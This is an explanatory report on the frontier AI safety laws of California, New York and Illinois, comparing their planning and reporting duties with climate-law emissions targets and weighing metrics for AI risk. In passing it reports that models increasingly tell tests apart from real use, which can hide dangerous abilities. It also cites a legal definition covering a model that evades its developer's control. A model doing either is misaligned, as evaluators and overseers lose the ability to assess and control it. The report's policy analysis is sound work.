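# Binding Targets and Reporting Duties for Frontier AI Risk in US State Law

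## Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and the state laws so far

State frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the most powerful AI systems, with the aim of preventing very large accidents and attacks. California enacted the first in September 2025, followed by New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The three acts share most of their wording. They require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and notify the state of serious incidents. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. None of the acts sets a numerical limit on how much risk a developer may run, unlike climate laws that set an emissions level and a date for reaching it.

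### What a frontier model is

"Frontier" refers to the most advanced capabilities of AI systems at a given time. To define it in law, legislators needed a test that a company could apply early, ideally before training starts. All three legislatures chose the amount of computation used in training.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The statute, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A general chatbot model meets this definition, but a program that only reads X-rays would not, however much computing went into it.

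Training is the process of adjusting a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total count of them. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. It measures a quantity of work, like litres of fuel burned, and not a speed. For a language model, engineers often estimate it with a rule of thumb:

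training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where a token is a word or fragment of a word in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the line. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that much work. Ten thousand such chips would need roughly four months.

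Developers must count the compute used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes to an earlier model.

Compute measures input and is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a smaller model could also turn out to be dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. For now, the heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train frontier models and had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

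### What counts as catastrophic

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, define catastrophic risk in almost the same words as SB 53. The definition has several elements, and a risk must satisfy all of them.

There must be a foreseeable and material risk. It must come from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model, so a model that sits unreleased on a company's servers is within reach. That activity must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

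- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act, without meaningful human oversight, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out a good deal. A court would struggle to treat a thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each as a single incident, even though they total $2 billion. The second item on the list also seems to exclude a billion-dollar cyberattack in which a criminal directs a model step by step, because a human oversees the model throughout. Legislators also specified that a fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage. They excluded risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal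 government, and from a model's combination with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The definition of catastrophic risk sets numerical thresholds for severity (50 people, $1 billion) but not for probability. It leaves judges to interpret "foreseeable" and "material." Two developers could estimate the yearly chance of a 51-death incident at one in a hundred and one in a million, and the definition gives no figure at which the risk becomes material or unacceptable. It determines what the plans and reports must cover but does not itself prohibit anything.

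### From a veto to three statutes

California's legislature made its first attempt in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to put that report into law. Analysts for the California State Assembly (2025) called the new bill much narrower than SB 1047 and described its approach as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety.

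The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none, but that vote is poor evidence of support for the present act, which Assembly amendments put into the bill on 5 September 2025, after the Senate had voted (California Legislature, 2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) called it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country.

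New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that that version would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", measured as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damages.

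Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. Her stated reason, in an accompanying memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also pointed to pressure from the technology industry, which had conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the amendments replaced much of the RAISE text with California's. They also dropped a second threshold of $100 million in training costs and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Hochul signed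 the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* (2026), which cites a law firm's client alert. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers, writing in April, called the signing recent.

Illinois passed SB 315 quickly and with little opposition. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records a Senate vote of 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026 and a House vote of 110 to 0 six days later, and lists sponsors from both parties. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) counts it as the third comprehensive state law on frontier AI and the first to require independent audits.

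Connecticut only partly counts as a fourth state. Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, but it applies the definition to foundation models and puts the compute threshold in the definition of the developer, as Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* notes. The act does not require developers to disclose anything to the public, according to Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation*. Its frontier provisions instead protect employees who report dangers, largely following California's model. Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to set up an internal channel for these reports, according to LexBlog. Only three states therefore have laws that require safety plans and incident reports, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) covers the same three.

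In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more AI bills, SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, as reported in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

### When each duty starts

SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026. New York's act and most of Illinois's begin a year later.

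| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
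| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts | None | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 | None | 1 January 2027 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | None | None | 1 January 2028 |

Lawyers disagree about when some of the duties in the Illinois column take effect. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) dates transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections to 2028, but the statute applies that date only to the framework and the audit. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later gets 90 days before the audit duty applies. The act as a whole takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also puts the whistleblower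 duties in 2027.

The start date is least clear for transparency reports, because they are in the same section as the framework requirement, and that section opens with the 2028 date. But the ban on false statements is also in that section and has no separate date, and the National Law Review's table puts the ban in 2027. A large developer's transparency report must also summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, which Illinois will not require until 2028. During 2027, that summary will have to rely on the frameworks that companies already write for California and New York.

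### Why states acted before Congress

The governors who signed these laws say they would have preferred a federal one. Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been "unwilling", and he blamed special interests, according to Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. He is reported as giving no proof of that motive. Newsom was still calling for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the California audit bills in September 2026. According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. Legislatures could therefore make an existing practice compulsory instead of designing a new regime. A state can also act without the other 49 because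 developers deploy frontier models nationwide, and Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers regard the three matching statutes as a de facto national standard for that reason. All three acts also leave room for Congress by letting developers satisfy at least their incident-reporting duties through an equivalent federal rule, if the state has designated one.

### Three kinds of legal duty

A legislature that wants to reduce a danger can impose a target for an outcome, a cap or ban on an activity, or a duty to plan, disclose and report. The easiest way to tell these apart is by what the state would have to prove in court.

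To enforce a target, the state must show that a measured result missed a required level on a required date. For example, a climate statute may require emissions to fall to a stated tonnage by a stated year. The regulated party can choose its own method, but someone must be able to measure the outcome.

To enforce a cap or prohibition, the state must show that a company exceeded the permitted amount or did the forbidden thing. A law that banned training runs above a certain size would be a cap, and a prosecutor would need to prove only the number of operations, not that the model was dangerous. The figure of 10^26 operations in the state laws could serve as such a cap, but legislators use it only to decide which companies the other duties apply to. The release ban in the first RAISE Act was also a prohibition, but it was harder to enforce because it depended on the developer's own judgement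 of what was unreasonable.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted only duties to plan, disclose and report. To enforce these duties, the state must show that a document was missing, late or false, or that the company did not do what its own document promised. A large developer is legally bound to comply with its framework, and the attorney general can sue if it does not, but the company chooses what the framework contains. New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A company can meet this requirement by naming its owners and contacts and paying a fee, however dangerous the model may be.

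A developer could therefore write a framework that tolerates a high level of risk, follow it faithfully and report everything on time without violating any of the three acts. Legislators in California and New York seem to have known this. Both legislatures stated in their findings that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care in proportion to the risks, but neither made such care a legal duty.

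The American Enterprise Institute defends the choice by arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That is a good argument against writing technical methods into law, but a weaker one against setting a target, which specifies only the result and leaves the method to the company.

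## How climate laws turn a statewide target into duties on companies

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 32* (2006), usually called AB 32, is the state's main climate law. It required California to bring its greenhouse gas emissions back to their 1990 level by 2020. No single company can meet or miss a statewide total, so legislators gave the State Air Resources Board the job of dividing it up. The target binds the board, which issues regulations that bind companies. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed the bill on 27 September 2006, after votes of 47 to 32 in the Assembly and 23 to 14 in the Senate, according to Ballotpedia's *California's AB 32, the "Global Warming Solutions Act of 2006"*.

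### The baseline and the target

Legislators left the board to set AB 32's limit in tonnes. The board had until 1 January 2008 to work out what the state had emitted in 1990 and, after a public workshop and a hearing, approve a limit equal to that level. In December 2007 it settled on 427 million tonnes.

The board had to combine six greenhouse gases, which cause very different amounts of warming per tonne, into one total. AB 32 therefore counts each gas in carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Under the scientific conversion factors the board first used, one tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2014 the board applied newer factors to the same 1990 emissions and recalculated the 1990 level as 431 million tonnes.

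The count also includes emissions from generating the imported electricity that Californians use and the power lost along the transmission lines. Otherwise a utility could have closed a gas plant near Los Angeles, bought coal power from another state, and reported a cut in emissions. AB 32 defines this kind of shift as leakage and requires the board to minimise it.

### Reporting and verification

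The board could not enforce a limit on emissions without knowing how much each plant emitted. AB 32 required the board to adopt rules by the start of 2008 for annual reporting, beginning with the sources that contributed most to statewide emissions. Companies had to keep comprehensive records of what they reported. The act also called for verification but left the board to decide who would do it.

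Under the board's regulation, most industrial facilities must report once they emit 10,000 tonnes a year. At 25,000 tonnes, they must also hire a board-accredited outside verifier. The verifier checks fuel records, meters and calculations, and states whether the reported total is free of material error, for which the board sets a threshold of 5%. A company must change its verifier after six years so that the verifier stays independent.

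For a plant that burns fuel, the underlying sum is simple:

emissions = fuel burned × emissions per unit of fuel

Natural gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units (a standard measure of heat). A plant that burns a trillion British thermal units of gas in a year therefore emits about 53,000 tonnes, and the verifier can check most of that against the gas bills. The law regulates tonnes emitted because scientists have already established how emissions relate to warming, so the board never has to measure how much any plant warms the planet.

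### The scoping plan

AB 32 next required the board to write a scoping plan, by 1 January 2009, showing where the cuts would come from. The board had to consult the state's energy agencies, estimate the plan's costs and benefits, and consider how much each type of source contributed to emissions. It also had to recommend an emissions level below which a source would not have to make cuts, and update the plan at least every five years.

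The board approved its first plan in December 2008. It forecast that emissions would reach 596 million tonnes in 2020 without further action, so the state needed to cut 169 million tonnes. The plan included cuts of about 32 million tonnes from car standards, 26 million from energy efficiency, 21 million from renewable electricity, 15 million from cleaner transport fuels and about 34 million from a cap on large emitters. Smaller measures brought the total to 174 million, slightly more than the state needed.

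Because a plan of this kind does not bind companies, AB 32 required the board to turn it into regulations by 1 January 2011, to take effect a year later. The regulations had to achieve the "maximum technologically feasible and cost-effective" reductions, which had to be real, permanent, quantifiable, verifiable and enforceable. The board also had to seek to minimise costs, avoid disproportionately burdening low-income communities, and give credit to companies that had already cut their emissions voluntarily.

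AB 32 applies the words "feasible" and "cost-effective" to the regulations, not to the 2020 limit itself. A cement company could therefore have argued that a particular rule cost too much for what it achieved, but if it won, the board would still have had to find the same emission cuts elsewhere.

### How the cap works

AB 32 allowed the board to set up a trading system but did not require one. The board set one up, and its cap has applied to power generation and large industrial plants since 2013 and to suppliers of transport fuel and natural gas since 2015.

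The board issues a limited number of allowances for each year and generally lowers the number over time. Each allowance permits one tonne of emissions. The board gives some to companies free and sells others at quarterly auctions, and companies can trade them or save them for later. Each company must surrender enough allowances to match its verified emissions. It can instead cover a small share with offsets, which are credits for emission cuts made outside the capped sectors, such as in forestry.

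Suppose a cement plant emits 100,000 tonnes in a year and receives 70,000 free allowances. At an illustrative price of $30 each, buying the other 30,000 it needs costs $900,000. If the plant's engineers can cut 10,000 tonnes for $20 a tonne, the company spends $200,000 on the work and saves $300,000 on allowances, for a net saving of $100,000. If their cheapest option costs $50 a tonne, the company will buy allowances instead, and a plant somewhere else will make the cut more cheaply. The state's total emissions are the same in both cases.

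Now suppose the plant surrenders only 95,000 allowances for its 100,000 tonnes. Under the board's regulation it owes four allowances for every tonne it failed to cover on time. A shortfall of 5,000 tonnes becomes a debt of 20,000 allowances, and the company pays $600,000 to settle what it could have covered for $150,000. (The example compresses the calendar. Plants generally surrender allowances for 30% of a year's emissions the following November and settle the remainder at the end of a longer period, usually three years.)

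If the company still refuses to pay, the state can use its ordinary air pollution law. AB 32 treats a breach of any of the board's climate regulations as the release of an air contaminant, so the company faces the existing penalties for that, and a court can order it to stop the breach. The state does not have to prove that the missing tonnes harmed anyone.

### Later targets

Under AB 32, the 2020 limit would stay in force until the legislature changed it. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 32* (2016) then added a stricter limit to the same part of the code, and AB 1279 added another in 2022. All three limits use the same baseline.

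| Statute | Target | Approximate level, in million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| AB 32 (2006) | Return to the 1990 level by 2020 | 431 |
| SB 32 (2016) | 40% below the 1990 level by 2030 | 259 |
| AB 1279 (2022) | 85% below the 1990 level by 2045, and net zero | 65 |

"Net zero" means that the state must remove or store as much greenhouse gas as it still emits.

California met the first target four years early. Emissions in 2016 were about 429 million tonnes, just under the limit, according to the board's inventory. The cap was probably not the main reason, since the board had expected it to provide only a fifth of the planned cut and most of the rest to come from rules on cars, fuels, buildings and electricity. The programme's cost to the state's economy is disputed.

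AB 32 authorised the trading system only until the end of 2020. In 2017, AB 398 extended it to 2030. In September 2025, Governor Newsom signed AB 1207 and SB 840, which together extend it to 2045 and rename it "cap-and-invest".

### Safety valves

A cap fixes the quantity of emissions and lets the price of allowances move. If cuts are harder than the board expected, companies will bid against each other for too few allowances, and the price could climb very high. AB 32 as first passed did not limit the price.

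AB 398 required the board to set a price ceiling, which was $65 in 2021 and rises each year by 5% plus inflation. When the price reaches the ceiling, the board sells allowances from a reserve. If the reserve runs out, the board must sell companies as many extra permits as they need to comply, and spend the money on real emissions cuts of at least the same size elsewhere. The cement plant's 30,000 allowances could therefore have cost at most $1.95 million in 2021. In exchange, the state has less certainty about emissions within the capped sectors, because companies may exceed the original cap.

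The California Legislature's *Health and Safety Code section 38599* also lets the governor postpone the deadline for a single regulation, or for the state as a whole, in "extraordinary circumstances, catastrophic events, or threat of significant economic harm". The new date must be the earliest feasible one, and the delay cannot exceed a year unless the governor grants another. The governor must notify the legislature in writing within ten days. The section has the same wording today as in 2006.

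This power is broad because Section 38599 does not define significant economic harm, require the legislature's consent, or limit how many times a governor can renew the delay. But the governor can change only the dates, not the number of tonnes, and must act openly and answer for the decision. The section does not give agencies the same power.

### When the agency does not act

A statewide target applies to companies only through regulations, so an agency can defeat it by not writing them. Courts in Massachusetts and New York have ruled on what happens when an agency fails to issue them.

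Massachusetts passed its Global Warming Solutions Act in 2008 and based it largely on California's. The act requires an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2050, and the state set an interim target of a 25% cut by 2020. Officials expected existing programmes to deliver a cut of about 18%, leaving a gap of about seven percentage points. The act also required the Department of Environmental Protection to issue regulations, by 1 January 2012, "establishing a desired level of declining annual aggregate emission limits" for sources of greenhouse gas.

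The department missed that date. A group of residents petitioned it in November 2012, then sued in 2014 together with environmental groups. The department argued that the phrase "desired level" called only for aspirational targets, and that three of its existing programmes were enough anyway. A lower court agreed that the programmes substantially complied.

The state's highest court reversed that judgment in May 2016. Writing for the court in *Kain v. Department of Environmental Protection*, Cordy (2016) reasoned that a regulation is by definition not aspirational, and that legislators could have written "goal" if they had wanted only a goal. The court read "desired" as "prescribed as requisite", one of its possible meanings, because that reading fitted the purpose of the act. The department therefore had to set binding limits that fell every year on the total mass of greenhouse gas from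 several groups of sources.

The three existing programmes failed that test. One covered sulfur hexafluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas that insulates electrical equipment. The department had lowered the permitted leakage rate from 3.5% of the gas in a facility's equipment in 2015 to 1.0% in 2020, but this did not cap total leakage. A utility with 10,000 pounds of the gas could leak 350 pounds under the 2015 rate. If it expanded to 40,000 pounds, it could leak 400 pounds under the 2020 rate. The rules for cars had the same flaw, because they limited average emissions per vehicle while the number of vehicles could grow.

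The remaining programme, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, did set a cap. Nine north-eastern states used it to limit carbon dioxide from power plants and trade allowances. But a Massachusetts plant could emit more by buying allowances from another state, so the programme could not guarantee a cut within Massachusetts. The court also noted that legislators had set it up under a different statute and had already counted its effects.

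The department's best objection was that a fixed cap on a group of sources would keep new businesses out. The court replied that a clause in the act expressly allows new and expanding facilities if they follow the regulations (AB 32 has the same clause), and that a cap on a whole group lets the state divide the allowed tonnes among existing and new sources. Cordy wrote that if the limit still kept some businesses out, that was the legislature's choice.

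The court only declared what the law required, without ordering the department to act by a given date, but the declaration was enough to bring about a cap on power plant emissions. The state adopted the cap in 2017, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Upholds GHG Caps for Electricity Sector*. The same court upheld it in 2018, in an opinion in the Caselaw Access Project that describes the act's restrictions as "legally binding".

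### The New York order and the retreat that followed

New York began in much the same way but missed its deadline for adequate regulations. The Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act of 2019 required emissions to fall 40% below 1990 levels by 2030 and 85% below by 2050. The Department of Environmental Conservation converted those percentages into limits in tonnes, and a 22-member council finished a scoping plan, both on time. The department then had until about 1 January 2024 to issue regulations that would "ensure compliance" with the limits. It issued some rules but conceded that they fell far short. Four environmental and community groups sued in March 2025.

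By then the department was arguing that compliant regulations were "infeasible". Schreibman (2025), in *Decision & Order*, examined what the department meant by that word. The department objected to the cost, which it believed consumers could not bear, but did not claim that the cuts were scientifically impossible. It had the expertise, and one version of the regulations was finished or nearly so.

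Judge Schreibman held that it was not up to the department to decide whether the targets were too expensive, because legislators had specified a result and used the word "shall". He did not rule on whether the department was right about the cost. He relied on two 1994 decisions in which New York's highest court made New York City carry out a recycling law and set up an independent budget office, the latter despite a budget shortfall. An agency that thought the targets too expensive could issue the regulations anyway and leave the politicians to deal with the results, or it could ask the legislature to change the law, but it could not do nothing. Schreibman also noted that the department's delay may have raised the costs it complained of.

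He set a deadline of 6 February 2026 so that the legislature would have time to meet first. Governor Hochul objected that the decision "fails to factor in the realities of today", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Court Orders State Agency to Issue Regulations Implementing Climate Act*, and cited inflation, possible energy shortages and a hostile federal government.

The deadline never took effect because the department appealed on 25 November 2025, which automatically suspended the order under New York law, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Citizen Action of New York v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation*. In January the trial court refused to extend the deadline. In February the appeals court left the suspension in place but agreed to hear the case faster.

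Meanwhile the governor sought to change the law through the legislature. In February 2026 a state energy authority estimated that meeting the 2030 target could cost some upstate households that use oil and gas more than $4,100 a year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Budget Amends the State's Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act*. The authority was part of an administration that wanted the law changed, so its estimate deserves some caution. But independent experts also doubted that the state could still meet the target. In Grist's *New York backtracked on its climate goals. Here's why*, Al McGartland, a former chief economist of the federal Environmental Protection Agency, said that meeting it would have been very difficult and that the change gave the state time to do the job carefully. Supporters of the original law complained that the governor had pushed the changes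 through without proper debate.

The legislature amended the act in the state's budget for fiscal year 2027. The department now has until 31 December 2028 to issue its regulations, according to National Law Review's *New York's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Amends Climate Act and SEQRA*. The amendment replaces the 40% cut by 2030 with a 60% cut by 2040, which the regulations need to achieve only "to the maximum extent feasible and cost effective". The department must also consider affordability and economic growth. Grist called New York the first state to weaken a mandatory climate law that its legislature had passed.

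Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig expected the new deadline to make the claims about lateness moot. According to Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *Eight Things New York Can Do To Meet Its Climate Goals* (2026), the 85% target for 2050 and a separate requirement for a zero-emission electricity grid by 2040 remain in place, and the department has not yet issued its regulations.

The lawsuit therefore did not produce the regulations the plaintiffs wanted, but it helped force a public decision. National Law Review attributes the amendments to the court order, and legislators had to vote to weaken a law that the department had been quietly failing to carry out. A binding target lasts only while the legislature supports it, but officials cannot lawfully abandon it on their own.

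### What the model depended on

All of this relied on a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which lets a regulator compare a refinery with a landfill, add their emissions together and sell permits for either. It is less clear whether AI risk has any such unit. Even for greenhouse gases, the unit depends on a choice that legislators can change. New York originally compared gases by the warming they cause over 20 years, and the 2026 amendments changed that to 100 years. Methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down fairly quickly, so on widely used scientific estimates a tonne of it counts as about 84 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years but only about 28 over 100. A landfill that leaks 1,000 tonnes of methane a year now counts for about 28,000 tonnes instead of 84,000, though it leaks as much as before.

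A percentage cut also needs a baseline that regulators can reconstruct. California's board calculated the 1990 total about 17 years later, from records of fuel and industrial activity kept for other reasons. Because the baseline year had already passed, companies could not raise their emissions in that year to make later cuts look larger.

Legislators in all three states left most decisions about who would make the cuts to an agency with technical staff, reporting data and the power to issue binding rules. These decisions are worth a lot of money to the companies concerned. In the cement plant example, the 70,000 free allowances are worth $2.1 million at $30 each, and the board could have given the plant fewer. AB 32 therefore gave the board criteria for distributing allowances, including fairness, cost and credit for early action.

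Finally, someone outside the government had to be able to sue. The plaintiffs in Massachusetts and New York relied on general laws that let people challenge a state agency, and they succeeded because each climate act contained the word "shall", a date and a measurable result. Courts are much less willing to step in where an agency has to use its judgement. In February 2026 a New York appeals court refused to make the state take stronger action against a hazardous waste plant, because enforcement decisions are discretionary (Krebs, 2026, *New York Appellate Court Dismisses Green Amendment Claim*). New York's amended climate act also leaves more to the agency's judgement. A plaintiff can easily prove it if the department misses its 2028 deadline, but challenging weak regulations issued on time will be much harder, because the plaintiff will have to show that stronger ones were feasible and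 cost-effective.

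## What a numerical target for AI risk could measure

Climate regulators could divide a statewide target among companies because scientists had already linked tonnes of greenhouse gas to warming. A legislature that wanted a similar target for AI would first have to choose what to measure. The main options are the computation used in training, the abilities a model shows in tests, the estimated probability and severity of harm, and the number of incidents.

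Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that thresholds for compute, capability and risk serve different purposes. A compute threshold identifies models that warrant closer scrutiny. A capability threshold triggers safety measures once a model can do something dangerous. A risk threshold defines how much risk is acceptable, which helps a regulator or company decide where to set the capability threshold. They would not yet let a risk threshold alone determine whether a company may release a model, because they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable.

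### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest of the four to verify. A developer can forecast the number of operations before a training run starts, and an inspector could check the total against the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran.

But compute is only a rough guide to capability, which is itself only a rough guide to danger. The link between compute and capability may also be weakening. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it answers. The state laws do not count this computation.

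A statewide cap on training compute would therefore not hold risk to a set level. Koessler and colleagues think compute should serve only as a first filter, as it already does in the state laws.

### Tested capabilities

Developers measure capabilities by giving a model sets of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and scoring the results. An outside tester with enough access can repeat the tests. Some thresholds already contain numbers. In OpenAI's safety framework, one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

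The tests can miss a good deal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research literature, notes that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or worse tools than its eventual users will have. Small changes in the wording of a task can also shift the score. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A developer that must score below a legal limit would also have little reason to test hard.

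Even a perfect test would measure only what a model can do. How many people get hurt also depends on who wants to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well their targets are defended. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a model could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing each capability threshold with a measurable standard for safeguards, and using a model of how harm would come about to check that the pair keeps risk within a stated tolerance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state tolerates a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and that an AI model without safeguards would create a risk of 1 in 100. The safeguards must then remove 99% of the risk. If the next AI model would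 create a risk of 1 in 50, they must remove 99.5%. A state could enforce the threshold and the standard by testing the AI model and its safeguards, without debating the probabilities again each time.

### Estimated probability and severity

An estimate of risk is the only candidate that directly describes what the legislature wants to limit. Campos and colleagues would express a risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time, such as a less than X% chance per year of $Y million in damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would limit the yearly probability of a scenario, such as an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure.

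Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size can hide important differences. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 million, but few governments would treat them alike. For this reason, regulators in other industries often set several limits, permitting a lower probability for larger accidents.

A limit on risk has two advantages. It puts cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale, so that a company does not spend heavily on the smaller danger. Because the state sets the limit in advance, a company cannot decide what level of risk is acceptable after seeing its own estimate.

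But the state would have to define the target's scope carefully. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 12-month window suits the business calendar but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. AI could also cause harm anywhere in the world, so a California target that counted only victims in California would leave out most of the people at risk.

The state would also have to choose a baseline. Many developers assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, including their own previous models and those of competitors. If each new release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, every developer can pass its own test while the risk grows about 2.6-fold over ten releases, which an absolute limit would prevent.

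The main difficulty is producing the estimate. Past incidents provide little data, researchers don't understand well why models fail, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might attack. Koessler and colleagues add that a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, so a regulator might have to produce its own.

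One technique is to break a disaster into steps and ask different experts to estimate the chance of success at each. The steps in a biological attack could be having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. In an invented example, a group without AI has a 20% chance of succeeding at each step once it has completed the one before, so its overall chance is 0.2^5, or 0.032%. If a model doubles the chance at two of the steps, the overall chance rises fourfold to 0.128%. This method makes the reasoning visible, but errors multiply across the steps. If the experts' estimates are too low by a factor of two at every step, the total will be too low by a factor of 32.

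In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. They recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety and accepting "good, not perfect" ones. This is sensible advice for a cautious company, but it is harder to base a legal penalty on it. If a regulator's estimate runs from 0.01% to 1% and the legal limit is 0.1%, a court has no obvious way to decide whether the company broke the law.

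### What developers' frameworks contain

Developers could make a legislature's job easier by stating their own risk tolerances in numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked for such numbers in 12 companies' published frameworks. It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria in four groups, which counted equally towards the total: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider", and two further researchers reviewed every score.

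The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%.

Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. None of the 12 companies stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Some put a number on severity. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, and OpenAI to thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But neither gave the probability it would accept, which is also missing from the statutory definition of catastrophic risk.

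Companies can also remove numbers they adopted voluntarily. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous speed-up in AI research. The next version replaced this figure with the phrase "substantially accelerating", and Stelling and colleagues lowered the framework's score.

These scores depend on the evaluators' judgement, and a different team might well have given Anthropic 45% or 25%. The evaluators come from SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger risk management, and they drew their criteria from the framework that Campos and other SaferAI researchers had proposed. SaferAI had also helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework. The evaluators judged published promises, not what companies do internally, and they assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The finding that the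 documents state no probability depends much less on judgement, because anyone can check it by reading them.

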